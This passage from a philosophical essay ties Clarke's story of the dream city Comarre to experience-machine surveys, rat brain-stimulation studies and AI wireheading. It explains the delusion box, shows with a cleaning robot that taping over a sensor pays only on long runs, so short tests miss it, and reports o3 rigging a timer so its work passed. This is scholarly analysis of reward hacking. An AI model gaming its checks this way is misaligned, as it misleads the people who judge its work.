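That is a swing of about 40 percentage points, and status quo bias explains only part of it. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a later talk, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points to removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's scenario, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. He thinks the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

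Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable. A person might think reality is good in itself and still advise Boris to choose the machine, because the extra pleasure outweighs that good. The gap between De Brigard's prison and Monaco results fits this view quite well. Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose the real life for him.

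The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That option might not have changed much, since only one of the 73 explained the choice by saying that it made no difference. Its better objection is that nobody can be completely certain that reality is worthless, so even a convinced hedonist should choose it when they would lose no happiness by doing so. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much happiness they would give up for it.

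Weijers's 2018 slides also report a new survey, which asked what people would miss outside the machine. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in one. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all moved into their own machines and would be out of reach whatever they chose. Of these, 68% accepted. Much of people's apparent preference for reality may be reluctance to leave their family and friends.

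Hindriks and Douven's study *Nozick's experience machine* (2018) supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill changes how someone feels but leaves him among his friends, so the pill version doesn't test quite the same thing.

The younger sleeper mentions nobody he has left behind, and by his own account the world gave him nothing. He resembles the people in Weijers's survey who had recently felt depressed, who were more likely to accept the machine, though Weijers warned that he had searched many variables for correlations. Status quo bias doesn't explain this man well, because he had lived outside for forty years and inside for a few weeks, and he had gone to great trouble to change his situation. A better reason to doubt him is that he has been awake for only about a minute. Peyton was still grieving for his island hours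 after he left it, so it would be fairer to ask the man again after a week.

### What people choose and what is good for them

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and people can prefer what is bad for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. Nozick's defenders can reply that the argument needs only an inference to the best explanation. If nearly everyone cares about something for its own sake, perhaps that is because it is worth caring about. This is reasonable, but the surveys still matter because a bias would explain the same refusals to enter the machine without supposing that reality has any value.

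A student who keeps his virtual life may also be choosing badly, so De Brigard's results weaken one piece of evidence against mental-state theories without supporting those theories. The younger sleeper is an adult who knows where he is, so his wishes give Peyton a strong reason not to drag him out of bed. Whether his life is going well is a separate question, but Peyton treats those wishes as settling it when he decides that Comarre is not evil.

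### Thordarsen and Peyton

Two people in the story knew what Comarre offered and stayed awake. One was Thordarsen, who built it. When Peyton sees a half-finished circuit in Thordarsen's study and remarks that something seems to have interrupted the work, the Engineer confirms it and explains that Thordarsen was not like the others. He often told the robots that he had found happiness in building Comarre. He kept saying he would join the sleepers, but there was always one last improvement to make, and one day the Engineers found him lying in the study. Peyton thinks it was a rather noble end, because Thordarsen had known the joy of creation and his bitterness had left him.

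Thordarsen is an excellent example for Nozick of someone who wants to do things and not just experience doing them. He could presumably have dreamed of building better cities than Comarre with no setbacks, yet he kept soldering. But he isn't much of a problem for hedonism. He was happy, so he may have given up little happiness by staying awake. He also never rejected the dream but meant to have it later, and status quo bias would lead us to expect people to put off a big change.

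Thordarsen is more of a problem for Peyton's defence of the city. He too came to Comarre because the world had disappointed him, and he found peace there without going to sleep. Few people have his talent, and the younger sleeper may have had nothing comparable to turn to. Still, Peyton learns Thordarsen's story only minutes after deciding that the dream is the unhappy man's only hope, and he doesn't reconsider.

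On his way out of Comarre, Peyton stops at the bend in the road to look back at the black opening, and his sense of triumph disappears. He knows he will never forget the promise of peace and endless happiness behind those walls, and he fears that nothing he achieves outside will compare with the bliss Comarre gives freely. For a moment he sees himself coming back along the same road, old and ill, in search of oblivion. Then he shrugs it off, and once he is clear of the city he opens the notebook and cheers up.

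Peyton suspects that he would be happier if he stayed, but he leaves, as Nozick expects people to do. He also pictures his return as a nightmare, though hedonism implies that returning would be the best thing that could happen to him. A hedonist can answer that people also dread going to the dentist, even when it is good for them, and that Peyton remembers almost nothing of the happiness he is judging. Peyton is afraid that he may change his mind. He imagines himself on the road back, old and sick, with less to hope for from the world. That older man might give a stranger who woke him much the same answer that Peyton has just heard.

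## Wireheading in people and in AI systems

Peyton fears the road back to Comarre much as a former addict fears a relapse. The city's sleepers might be called wireheads, a term that means one thing for people and another for AI systems. Comarre resembles each kind of wireheading in a different way.

### The rat and the lever

James Olds, an American psychologist, went to McGill University in 1953, where a graduate student named Peter Milner taught him to implant electrodes in rats. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of what happened next. Olds was aiming at a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but one electrode missed. He gave that rat's brain a mild shock whenever the animal went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back there. At first he put this down to curiosity. The next day he steered the rat to corner B within five minutes by giving it a shock for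 every step in the right direction.

He then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat received the shock halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, and it always stopped there and never went on to the food.

Olds let a rat press a lever to stimulate its own brain. After a few minutes of learning, it pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current half an hour later, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner announced the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself because the rats worked for it about as readily as for natural rewards.

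The rat's nap doesn't fit the popular image of an animal that can't stop pressing the lever. The rat wanted the current very much while it was available, but gave up quickly when the lever stopped working. Peyton takes much longer to get over his island. One free shock was enough to start the rat pressing again, which *Dopamine and Beyond* calls the priming effect. It adds that rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

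### Wanting and liking

Olds thought the rats pressed the lever because the stimulation was pleasant. Researchers later found that lever pressing involves dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and for years most believed it produced pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed this too. He recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues took wanting and liking to be two aspects of the same thing.

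Robinson and Berridge's own experiments changed their minds about dopamine. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can see whether a rat likes a taste without making it work for anything. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, so they still liked sweetness even though they no longer wanted it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without making them like it more.

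Something similar happens in people. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling they could report, or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but still pressed the cocaine button more often.

A rat that presses a lever thousands of times may get little pleasure from it. This ought to worry the Decadents, who wanted pleasure from Comarre. A machine that only made people want to stay would keep them there just as well, and nobody outside could tell the difference. Clarke does suggest that his city provides real pleasure. Peyton is content on the island and isn't striving for anything, and the younger of the two sleepers he wakes speaks of peace, which is not how people usually describe a craving.

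### A wire with a world attached

The rat has to press again for each pulse of current, and it has no false beliefs about where it is. A sleeper in Comarre does no work for his happiness and has a whole imagined life to be happy about, with a beach, a village and people he loves. When the old man wakes, he calls for Nyran and Cressidor rather than begging for a feeling.

Still, the projectors suspend the sleepers' judgment and supply emotion directly, so the beach may add little to what they feel. Clarke's builders could perhaps have left out the scenery. But then the old man would have had nothing to be attached to, and his life would have been much closer to the rat's.

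### The delusion box

In an AI system, wireheading targets the reward signal. A machine that learns by reinforcement tries various actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Its designers want it to clean a room or win a game, but the machine receives only a number, which reaches it through sensors and circuits that it may be able to interfere with.

Ring and Orseau turned this into a formal problem in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a delusion box that sits between the world and an agent's senses and at first passes everything through unchanged. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The box applies the program to what comes back from the world, and the agent sees only the result.

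Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents. All are variants of AIXI, an ideal learner that considers every computable world consistent with what it has seen. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what a perfect maximiser would do.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward it sees to 1 |
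| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judging by its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Feeds itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

Suppose the first agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since it gives a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.8, that threshold is about 83%.

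Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau don't present them as proofs. The results are still plausible. Three of the agents have goals that depend on their own inputs, so they take the most direct way to produce the inputs that meet those goals. The knowledge-seeking agent can't learn anything about the world from a program it wrote itself.

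Peyton resembles the knowledge-seeking agent, but he spent part of the night dreaming of a beach, where he had no use for knowledge. The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper may explain why. There they let the environment rewrite the agents' code, and the knowledge-seeking agent has to prevent this to keep choosing intelligently. Peyton didn't know he had anything to protect, and the city took away his curiosity while he slept.

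The same part of the paper oddly resembles the founding of Comarre. An agent that wants to enjoy its delusions must stay intact, so the goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe place in the real world. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The Decadents hid their city, and Thordarsen built the Engineers to look after it, apparently long after the others had fallen asleep. When Peyton threatens the projectors, one Engineer pulls him away from the controls and then strikes a bargain with him.

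### Covering the sensor

A hypothetical cleaning robot works for 100 steps. At each step, a sensor checks the room and gives the robot 1 point if the room looks clean. Cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8 per step, so the robot can expect 80 points if it cleans. If it instead spends the first 5 steps taping a picture of a clean room over the sensor, it earns nothing during those steps but 1 point at each of the remaining 95, for a total of 95 points.

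A robot that maximises points covers the sensor with tape, because doing so earns 95 points instead of 80. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this kind of trick by separating the inner reward, which depends on the real state of the world, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The tape breaks the link between them, so the observed reward is 1 however dirty the room gets.

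Whether cheating earns the robot more points depends on the length of the job. Over N steps, honesty earns 0.8N points and cheating earns N − 5, so cheating earns more only if N is greater than 25. Over 20 steps, an honest robot gets 16 points and a cheating one gets 15. An owner who tests the robot for 20 steps will therefore see it clean properly, but it may cheat when he leaves it running for the afternoon.

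Suppose another robot predicts what each plan would lead to and judges the result by its present goal of clean rooms. It expects the room to be clean for 80 steps if it cleans and for none if it spends its time on the tape. It also predicts that the tape would earn more points, but earning points is not its goal, so it cleans.

Hibbard proposed building agents of this second kind. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives his health and human relations as examples of what he cares about now, and concludes that judging outcomes by such present concerns is the natural way to avoid wireheading. These agents need an accurate model of the world, but he thinks an agent without one will have simpler problems anyway. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

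The proposal is hard for the designers to carry out. They used points because they had no direct way to give a machine the goal of clean rooms.

### The sleeper and the city

A sleeper in Comarre is like an agent whose inputs somebody has replaced. Ring and Orseau compare their agents with human drug users, and find the reinforcement-learning agent a poor match because it can fake its reward and still see the world clearly. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer, since they have to replace their observations of the world and so can no longer see it, which is also true of the sleepers. But the agents write the program for the delusion box themselves, and Ring and Orseau assume that the world outside the box has no access to that program. In Comarre the city writes the program, so Peyton didn't tamper with his own senses, and it would be unfair to say he cheated.

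The city fails because its machines have the wrong job, which is to produce satisfaction whether or not the sleeper has anything he values. They do that job properly. If they had wireheaded themselves, they would have rigged whatever measures a sleeper's contentment and stopped providing the dreams.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes one way this sort of mistake arises. When people give machines reward functions, they often mix up what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Peyton's island may be an example, if he wanted rest only so that he could get back to work.

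Wireheading in people differs from wireheading in AI systems because the person's own good is at stake. When a cleaning robot has 95 points and the room is filthy, nobody is better off, and the robot has failed by the standard its designers chose. A sleeper in Comarre is a person, so no designer has the standing to say what his life was for, and his happiness may matter in itself even if everything he believes about its source is false.

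Some of the sleepers also chose to go in, and Hibbard's remedy of judging outcomes by present goals wouldn't have stopped all of them. Peyton came to find out what Thordarsen had been working on, and staying in the dreams would defeat that goal. The younger sleeper came for peace, so he might have gone in even if he had predicted exactly what the projectors would do to him and judged it by that goal. The remedy protects an agent from having its goals replaced with easier ones, but it wouldn't have made the younger sleeper want more than peace.

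### Do trained systems want reward?

Ring and Orseau's agents maximise reward by definition. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this doesn't describe the systems people train. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. Turner doesn't expect training to produce agents like that by default.

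This is because reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to the action that earned it, and the system need not represent the reward at all. If the cleaning robot has never covered its sensor, training has never strengthened sensor-covering. The robot may end up caring about clean floors, or it may just have a habit of wiping things. Peyton is a decent human example, since years of enjoying engineering have left him wanting to do engineering rather than wanting the enjoyment by itself.

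Turner added in a 2023 note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system directly towards actions that scored well, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world. The essay doesn't cover agents that explicitly search for the plan with the most reward, so Turner and the delusion box don't really contradict each other. Even under Turner's account, a robot that stumbles on the tape during training will score 95 instead of 80, and training will then teach it to use tape. Much therefore depends on whether the system can reach the shortcut while it is still learning.

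METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring or set-up of its tasks. It did this in about 30% of its runs on AI research problems with a numerical score, but in under 1% of its runs on more general software tasks. It may have done so more often on the research problems because it could see the whole scoring program. In one of them, o3 had to make a program run faster, and it rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast.

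This is strong evidence that a capable model will cheat when it can see how its work is marked, but much weaker evidence that the model wants reward. The cleaning robot could cheat in three ways. It could push the dirt under the rug, leaving the sensor and the points system working normally. It could tape over the sensor, as o3 in effect did with the timer. Or it could break into the computer that keeps the points and write in any total. Only the last seizes the reward signal itself, and o3 had no such signal to seize, because METR was testing the model and not training it. To learn whether a model wants reward, an experimenter would have to offer it something like Turner's choice between the pizza and the reward.
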